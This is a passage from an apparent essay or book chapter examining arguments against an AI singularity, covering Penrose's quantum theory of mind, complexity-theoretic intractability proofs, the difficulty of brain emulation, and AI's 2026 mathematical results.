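A mind could do what no Turing machine can only if it relied on physics that no Turing machine can simulate, and standard quantum mechanics can be simulated. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with *n* qubits, its basic units of memory, by storing 2ⁿ numbers and updating them step by step. For 300 qubits that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the simulation can be impractically slow, but it gives the right probabilities. A quantum computer may therefore be much faster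 than an ordinary one on some problems, but it computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot. Evidence that the brain is a standard quantum computer would not support Penrose's view.

Penrose knows this, and proposes a change to quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. In the standard theory, a measurement yields one of those states at random. Penrose suggests that gravity makes superpositions collapse on their own, after a time of roughly

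τ ≈ *ħ*/*E*

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. A heavier or more widely separated superposition collapses sooner. Penrose further conjectures that the outcome is neither random nor computable. He has no equation that would say what the outcome is, so this part of the theory, the only part that would defeat a Turing machine, makes no predictions yet.

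The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the collapse Penrose describes might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move material around. *Orchestrated Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (Hameroff and Penrose, 1996) proposed that the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, compute together and then collapse in this way, and that each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

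The physicist Max Tegmark (2000) objected in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last. Collisions with water molecules and ions leak information about a superposition into its surroundings, and the superposition then behaves like an ordinary random mixture. Tegmark calculated that this process, called decoherence, takes 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and 10⁻¹³ seconds for an excitation in a microtubule. Neurons work on timescales of a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either.

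Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002) replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that Tegmark had calculated the wrong superposition. He assumed that charges move about 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, whereas in Hameroff and Penrose's model they move by about the size of an atomic nucleus. With that correction, the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds by Tegmark's formula. They estimated that it might last a hundredth to a tenth of a second, about what the theory needs, if the surrounding gel also orders the water and shields the tubes. The correction is fair, since Tegmark did use a different model, but the remaining factor of about a thousand depends on shielding that they assumed and did not measure.

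Two experiments published in 2024 have encouraged the theory's supporters. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules. The tubulin emitted light more efficiently once it had assembled into tubes, which fits their prediction that many molecules emit together as a single quantum system. This is good evidence for a collective quantum effect in warm microtubules, but these excitations last nanoseconds at most, about a million times shorter than a nerve impulse.

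In the other experiment, Khan and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*). The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness than without the drug. Michael Wiest, who led the work, argued in a 2025 review that this and related findings favour a quantum theory of consciousness. The findings do suggest that microtubules are involved in how anaesthetics work, but microtubules also carry supplies along neurons and influence how neurons signal to one another, so an ordinary chemical explanation would predict much the same delay.

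*Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse* (Donadi et al., 2021) tested whether gravity causes collapse, which neither of the other experiments did. In the simplest version of the idea, particles jitter as they collapse and should give off faint radiation. A detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found less radiation than that version predicts, which rules it out. Penrose maintains that his own version predicts no such radiation.

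To rescue the claim about Turing machines, experimenters would have to find long-lived superpositions in neurons, show that gravity collapses them, and show that the outcomes follow a non-computable rule that the brain uses for thinking. The 2024 work bears only on the first of these, and only weakly. Even success on all three would not rule out the Singularity. If evolution can build an organ that exploits non-computable physics, engineers might build a device that does so too, as Penrose allows. Vinge's biological route, improving the human brain, would also remain possible.

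### Infinitely precise numbers

A brain might compute things that no Turing machine can, without any new physics, if it could store numbers with infinitely many digits. Digital computers round numbers off, but the strength of a connection between neurons varies continuously. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied idealised neural networks whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. Such networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can. For example, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether that program stops. But there is a real number whose first binary digit records whether program 1 stops, its second whether program 2 stops, and so on. A network with that number as a connection strength can read off the digits one at a time.

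To hold the first thousand answers, the connection strength has to be right to one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever made, are good to about 18 decimal digits, enough for 60 answers. Maass and Orponen (1998) proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that an analogue network of fixed size, with a realistic amount of noise in its units, can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could. Such a network is weaker than a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape. For example, it can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match.

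Neurons are noisy, so this result applies to them. Even without noise, something would have had to set the digits of that connection strength to the right values. Natural selection could not have done so, because the hundredth digit makes no difference to whether an animal survives.

### Searle's argument is about understanding

John Searle's position doesn't imply that the singularity might never come, though Vinge thought it did. In Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since a program is only a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and shapes don't carry meanings.

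The thought experiment assumes that the program works. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) accepts that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, in the same sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He thinks this follows trivially from Church's thesis. It doesn't quite follow, because the thesis covers only what can be described as a set of exact steps, and Penrose disputes that the brain's operations fit that description. Searle also argues that computation is something observers read into an object, rather than a physical property. He claims that, under some description, the wall behind him is running a word processor. If he is right, brains aren't computers in any interesting sense, but it doesn't follow that computers can't do what brains do.

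Similar arguments are still appearing. *Un article de Google DeepMind* (2026), a French report on a paper by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, illustrates the paper's claim that no AI system will ever be conscious with the comparison that a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without ever making glucose. A simulation cannot make glucose, but a simulated mathematician could produce a valid proof, and a simulated engineer could produce a chip design that a factory can use. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that produce better designs. It would go ahead even if nothing in the machines understood those designs, and people would find it just as hard to follow.

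### Mathematical insight in 2026

Penrose's claim is different because he thinks a machine's lack of understanding limits what it can do. He expects this limit to show in mathematics, but in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

The most famous of these was the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function, closely tied to the prime numbers, takes the value zero. Jeffrey Lagarias (2002) proved in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* that the conjecture is equivalent to a statement about ordinary whole numbers. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. Then the hypothesis is true exactly if, for every *n*,

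σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*^*H* ln *H*

For *n* = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A short program could try each *n* in turn and stop if it finds one that breaks the rule. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops, which is the kind of claim Penrose's argument is about.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers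 written in different programming languages had accepted it.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, so it matters which of them had the insight. He steered the project towards a promising approach, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with choosing how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the hypothesis partly because a proof seemed to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection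 between distant areas. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis, without AI, in a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still checking.

The human share was smaller in the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator maps some smaller part of the space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space does the same, and the answer is no. CHIP's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes how the counterexample is built. It starts from operators on finite-dimensional spaces that turn every vector into zero after enough repetitions, joins them into larger and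 larger systems with small disturbances at each stage, and takes the limit. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof independently and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. The release credits the argument to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

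Counterexamples can be less impressive than proofs. When Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July with a single formula, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg remarked, in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, that there are a great many polynomials and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines. That explanation doesn't work for the invariant subspace problem, where one has to prove that an operator on an infinite-dimensional space leaves none of infinitely many closed subspaces in place. Most of the results aren't counterexamples, either. In October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 78 of these solutions, or 21%, were counterexamples.

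*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking AI models because they could not multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Then, within a few months of 2026, AI systems solved some of the dozens of open problems that were resolved, and people who relied heavily on AI solved the others. Those results partly measure what mathematicians and machines can do together, but the mathematicians were there before 2026, so the change is due to better machines.

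### What Penrose's defenders can still say

One defence of this view is that machines find answers without ideas. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest prize for mathematicians under forty, said in October that AI had solved problems but developed no new theory (Deutschlandfunk, *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen*, 2026). Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complains that the AI proofs she has examined obscure the ideas (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026). *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics was "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

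This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematics is for, but it does little to support Penrose's argument. He claimed that understanding gives people access to truths that machines cannot reach, and here the machines reached them first. The evidence that the machines lack ideas is also mixed. Roman Sauer, whose favourite technique turned up in two of OpenAI's solutions to very different problems, called them "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof looked to him, at first glance, "completely different", as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports. Solving a Millennium Prize problem used to be one of the feats that people said would change their minds about AI. Aaronson (2026),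 in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, has lost patience with people who name such a feat and then name another once AI has done it.

Blind search has no realistic chance of finding these proofs, which undermines another defence of the view, that the machines win by brute force. Fifty symbols can form about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand characters, and these proofs are much longer. Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the results in OpenAI's October release took on average about three hours of the computing that its paying customers use. So something running on a digital computer was guiding the search.

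Penrose's defenders have a stronger case if they rely on the exact wording of his argument. Every result that Lean has checked is a theorem of one fixed formal system. Given unlimited time, a very simple program that listed that system's proofs in order of length would reach the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Penrose's argument allows for this. He argues that insight is needed to step outside a formal system and see that its axioms deserve trust, and people still do this part. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a guarantee that they cannot accept a false theorem, but the guarantee is a proof that assumes set theory. By Gödel's theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mathematicians trust it for other reasons, and they chose it before any AI system existed.

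This reply preserves the argument but gives up most of its practical importance, because mathematicians rarely need new axioms and almost everything they publish follows from the usual ones. It is also unclear whether machines are worse than people at finding new axioms. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing described how to take a formal system, add the statement that it is consistent, and repeat the process with the stronger system, on into the infinite. A program can do this. It has no general rule for how far it can safely go, but nobody has shown that people have one.

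All that remains of Penrose's view is a possible difference between an idealised mathematician and every Turing machine. It would appear only in work that hardly anyone does, which doesn't include designing better chips or learning algorithms. Skill in mathematics may still not carry over to other tasks, and Understanding AI describes hypothetical models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Gödel's theorem wouldn't explain that failure, because planning a wedding is a finite problem.

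## The view that a brain cannot be emulated efficiently

A table of every possible lifetime would reproduce a person's behaviour, but nobody could ever build it. People who reject Penrose's argument can still hold that a similar gap between what is computable and what is practical explains why machines have not overtaken us. On this view, a Turing machine could do whatever a brain does, but either the right program would need too much computing power to run or nobody can find it.

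This claim is much more plausible than Penrose's because it requires no new physics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that the resources a computation requires matter to philosophers as well as engineers. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applied that argument to her own field in *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (2018).

### Three meanings of "efficient"

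Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes *n*² steps on a problem of size *n* is efficient, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. At *n* = 100, the first needs ten thousand steps and the second about 10³⁰. Faster chips hardly help with exponential growth, because a computer a thousand times faster could only handle a problem of size about 110 in the time the slower one needed for size 100.

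A method can pass this test and still run far too slowly. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and a simulation that tracked every atom would have to update each one roughly every femtosecond, or 10¹⁵ times for each second of brain time. The work grows more or less in proportion to the number of atoms, so the method is efficient in the complexity theorist's sense. But even at one operation per update, a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 10²³ seconds to simulate one second of thought, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Nobody proposes to emulate a brain like this. The amount of computation a realistic emulation would need depends on how much detail the model can leave out.

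A brain runs on about 20 watts. An emulation that drew a megawatt would use 50,000 times as much, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $100 an hour, about what many skilled professionals charge. High energy use could make machine minds scarce and expensive, but a laboratory that wanted a superhuman researcher would pay $100 an hour for one. The brain's low power consumption is also no evidence of an exponential barrier, because it concerns how much energy each operation uses, not how the number of operations grows.

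### The extended Church–Turing thesis

According to the extended physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine that can toss coins can simulate every physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this is true, no brain has an exponential advantage over an ordinary computer.

The thesis probably isn't quite true, because of quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient way for a quantum computer to split large numbers into their prime factors, and nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. Quantum computing is only a likely exception, because nobody has proved that no such method exists.

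The exception comes from entanglement. Entangled qubits cannot be described one at a time, so simulating *n* of them can take 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, fifty qubits require 18 petabytes of memory, and adding one more doubles that amount.

If neurons behave classically, each has its own state, so a simulation stores a few values for every neuron and connection and updates them at each step. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, so one step takes thousands of updates, multiplied by the number of values the model stores for each part. If those neurons were 302 entangled qubits, the computer might have to track 8 × 10⁹⁰ numbers. Doubling the size of a classical network doubles the number of updates if each neuron keeps the same number of connections, and quadruples it if every neuron connects to every other.

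Small pockets of entanglement would not make a brain exponentially hard to emulate. Describing a billion separate groups of ten entangled qubits takes only a billion times 2¹⁰ numbers, or about 10¹². Emulation would be exponentially hard only if entanglement spanned a great many parts of the brain and lasted long enough to affect what neurons do, which decoherence makes unlikely. If brains did work this way, engineers could use quantum computers to emulate them, and quantum computers are the reason for doubting the extended thesis.

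The Turing machine is a standard for what is computable, and nobody runs software on one. Some people nevertheless think computers are inefficient for the simpler reason that a Turing machine moves along its tape one square at a time. To check whether a string of a million symbols reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape needs on the order of 10¹² steps, because its head has to keep travelling from end to end. An ordinary computer needs about a million steps, since it can fetch any item from memory directly, and it can also work on many items at once.

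### Learning to behave like a person

If neurons are classical, running a model of a brain is not an exponential problem, but finding the model might be. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presented a mathematical proof that producing human-like AI by machine learning is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that would be human-like in situation *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. From them Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

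Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by blind guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin can be tiny, so long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia's probability of success can also be tiny, under the same condition.

The other assumptions are generous too. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program exists, and it may be quick to run. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these assumptions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with imperfect data.

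Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. The proof then runs as follows:

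1. Suppose a fast method *M* solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to *M*, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Run *M* many times, test each program it produces on fresh pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable, so *M* cannot exist.

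Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy" that looks human until somebody tests it rigorously. They apply the result to whole minds and to individual abilities such as language and reasoning.

The weak point is step 2, where the pairs needn't have anything to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, noticed that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. A method that learned only human behaviour would fail at step 2, and no contradiction would follow.

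To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do more than a decade ago. It would also prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

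The proof does show that some rules are quick to apply but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy's example is behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. A method that could learn everything would have to learn such rules, but a method for learning human behaviour would need to only if human behaviour followed rules of this kind.

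Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players make moves that the rules allow. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has suitable inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Children seem to have them, since each child picks up a language and the customs of a particular society from a few years of other people's behaviour. A child starts with a human brain, and so with much of the answer. Whether a machine could learn as well therefore depends on whether engineers can find biases that work as well, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

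A defender of the proof might say that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable rules. Guerzhoy doubts that people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. If the data include the steps people write down, the rules may be easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could predict the result, but that is hardly a failure to match human intelligence.

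The theorem's low standard is also in some tension with the performance of existing machines. Blind guessing scores close to zero, because a random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer to a question, and today's chatbots do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that their result concerns what happens as situations grow more complex without limit, so no finite list of successes can refute it. But for the same reason, the result does not rule out any particular level of performance.

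Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either the Earth was exponentially lucky or P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, and the proof of intractability assumes that P ≠ NP.

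This argument is less decisive than it looks. Any creature that evolution produced would have counted as a success, whereas Ingenia has to match a creature that already exists. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a match either, since Good's machine need not behave like a person.

### Modelling a system as complex as the brain

Dr Ingenia sees only what people do. Brain emulation would start from the measured structure of a brain, which supplies far more information, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022), an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, argue against this route. Simon (2023) called the book "formidable" in a review for *Dialectica*. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against imminent AI catastrophe and settled on this one.

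Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the nervous system's behaviour. The nervous system is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can make such a model of one. They conclude that there will never be a machine with human-level general intelligence, and therefore no singularity, which would need one. They think machines will not reach the general intelligence of a crow, and they compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine.

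On this view, the limit comes from the nature of complex systems, not from memory or processing speed, so Moore's law is irrelevant. Such a system has many kinds of parts, their interactions change over time and with the surroundings, and a constant flow of energy stops the whole from settling down. Its past behaviour is therefore a poor sample of its future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argue that, for this reason, nobody can collect a representative sample of human conversation on which to train a neural network. They also point out that the standard textbook of neuroscience has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics.

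The textbook is weak evidence, because Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in 1952 that modellers still use. The larger difficulty is that Landgrebe and Smith, unlike Penrose, accept that the brain obeys the known laws of physics, which a computer can simulate in principle. The obstacle they describe must therefore be a lack of computing resources or knowledge, though they call it mathematical. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly objected that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and do not prove that no other kind of theory could succeed. Rapaport also argued, in the version published in 2024, that a model may not have to be perfect and that perfection might even be unhelpful.

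One of their own examples supports Rapaport. They cite the lack of an exact general solution for the motion of many bodies under gravity as a case of mathematical impossibility. But astronomers can calculate the paths of the planets in small steps, accurately enough to land spacecraft on Mars. Aircraft engineers likewise simulate turbulent air well enough to use the results, although nobody has a complete theory of turbulence.

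The premise that a machine must emulate the nervous system has held up worst. Landgrebe and Smith's book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (Hastings 2024, *In Our Own Image*), and includes a section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". ChatGPT converses on almost any subject, and its developers did not model a nervous system to build it. The book's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they respond that such programs know nothing and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. That may be correct, but, as with Searle's room, a program's effects on the world depend on its output.

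Readers can accept their conclusion without finding it reassuring. Ragnar Fjelland's contribution to a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* (2024) is titled "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world".

A less sweeping argument is that the brain keeps turning out to be more complicated than modellers thought. Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, observed that futurologists compare the number of transistors with the number of neurons, while neuroscientists discover that one neuron does far more than one transistor. Loeb, a biomedical engineer, compared this to astronomy, where the known universe grew faster than rockets improved. The argument is a good warning against early forecasts, but discovering the brain's complexity does not make it harder to emulate. The brain was just as complicated before anyone studied it,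 and some of the newly discovered detail may make no difference to behaviour. Loeb allows that something like human intelligence may eventually result, and expects even crude artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

Someone could also emulate a system without being able to explain it. Ozkirli and colleagues (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argue that computational complexity may prevent neuroscientists from working out which brain activity goes with which behaviour. Similarly, nobody can tell how a large language model will answer a question by reading its billions of parameters, but running the model gives the answer in seconds. Someone emulating a brain would need to know what its parts do and how they connect, which is already hard, but wouldn't need a theory that links those parts to each thought.

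### Chaos

Landgrebe and Smith require a model that predicts what the brain will do, and chaos seems to make that hopeless, because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If, for illustration, an error in the simulated state of a brain doubled every 10 milliseconds, an error of one part in 10¹⁵ would reach full size in half a second. Each extra decimal digit of precision would delay this by only another 33 milliseconds.

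However, an emulation only has to produce typical behaviour, the sort of thing the person would do, rather than follow the original brain moment by moment. Even the brain itself could not repeat an identical trajectory, because synapses often fail, more or less at random, to pass on the signals that reach them. If a brain could start twice from exactly the same state, it would soon do two different things. Climate models similarly generate realistic winters without forecasting the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

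This argument applies to errors in the starting state but not to errors in the rules. A climate model with the wrong physics gets the climate wrong, and an emulation with slightly wrong synapses might drift into seizures or nonsense. How much error a brain can tolerate is an empirical question. A glass of wine alters synapses throughout the brain, yet the drinker usually still behaves like the same person. That suggests brains can tolerate a fair amount of error, although they also correct themselves, and an emulation would have to include the mechanisms that do this.

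### Why hardness in the worst case is not enough

A proof that inefficiency prevents a singularity would first have to define the task. Guerzhoy thinks cognitive science is not yet developed enough to define human-level performance precisely. The proof would then have to show that the task is hard for the cases and problem sizes that actually arise.

A worst-case result shows only that every fast method fails on some inputs, which may never come up in practice. Guerzhoy compares the proof by van Rooij and colleagues to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a family that contains intractable puzzles.

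Protein folding is a closer parallel. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is intractable in the worst case, even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second, and Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicts the shapes of a large share of real proteins well. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, so the hard cases are rare in living cells. Human behaviour may have gone through a similar selection, because languages and customs survive only if children can learn them.

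Cryptographers depend on problems that, as far as anyone knows, are hard in almost every case. An argument that starts from one of these problems would have to show that building a capable machine requires solving it, and would also have to cover machines that do not copy people. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about twenty years without playing much like them. A program that did the same in AI research could start Good's intelligence explosion even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

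## The view that the obstacle is software, diminishing returns or people

If affordable hardware could run a program that outdoes people at AI research, the program may be missing because nobody has worked out how to write it. Or people may write it and find that each improvement is harder than the last. There may also be too few researchers to get that far, or the people who could build it may decide to wait.

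### Nobody learns to write the software

In 1993 Vinge thought a failed singularity would show up as a shortage of design ability, with engineers unable to automate the work of improving chips. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested a simpler explanation, that we might never figure out how to "do the software".

In Vinge's scenario, programmers go on writing code much as before. They attempt bigger projects to exploit faster hardware, and these fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Attempts at total automation fail worst. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends because too few people buy faster chips, before any physical limit is in sight.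 Research on new materials, which relies on new computers, stagnates too. Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was. He did not expect this scenario to happen, and still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

Little of this view matches the 2020s. Transistors are shrinking more slowly because of physics and cost, while the chip industry is in its biggest boom. AI laboratories buy more computing every year, and language models write working programs from descriptions in ordinary English.

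The software explanation fits the twentieth century better, since nobody in 2000 knew how to write the software for Good's ultraintelligent machine. But computers were also too slow. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000, had a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it would have needed about 50,000 years to do the same training. Unless there is a method that needs far less computation, knowing today's methods in 2000 would not have been enough, because no computer was fast enough to use them.

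### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves explained why they expected the software to take so long. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that there are three ways to get this software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.

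Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require scientific progress to speed up enormously, but they expected it to slow down. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They did not think copying the brain would avoid this problem, because you can't learn how a bird flies from a complete diagram of its anatomy. AI programs built from scratch were brittle at the time, and one that played excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game.

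In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his book without answering its arguments. He objected that the brain cannot be as intricate as they supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

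The point about the genome is only half right. The genome limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but an adult brain also holds information from decades of experience, and the genome depends on cell chemistry that it does not specify. The planning problem is a single, favourable example, but it shows that methods can improve faster than chips.

Cannon (2011) gave a reply that has held up better than either, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but something similar happened with AI built from scratch. Engineers trained large neural networks on text, and the networks learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems without anyone explaining how people do these things. The engineers do not fully understand the networks either. The complexity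 brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but it blocks only approaches that depend on understanding how the mind works, and AI developers used one that doesn't.

### Each improvement costs more

A milder version of the brake applies to every kind of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it by splitting growth into two factors:

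growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the count also reflects spending on equipment. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, while the semiconductor industry's research effort grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher was therefore contributing one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

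Moore's law stayed on pace during those years because companies paid for the extra researchers. But it was vulnerable, partly because research effort had to double about every ten years to keep the pace constant, and no industry can do that forever.

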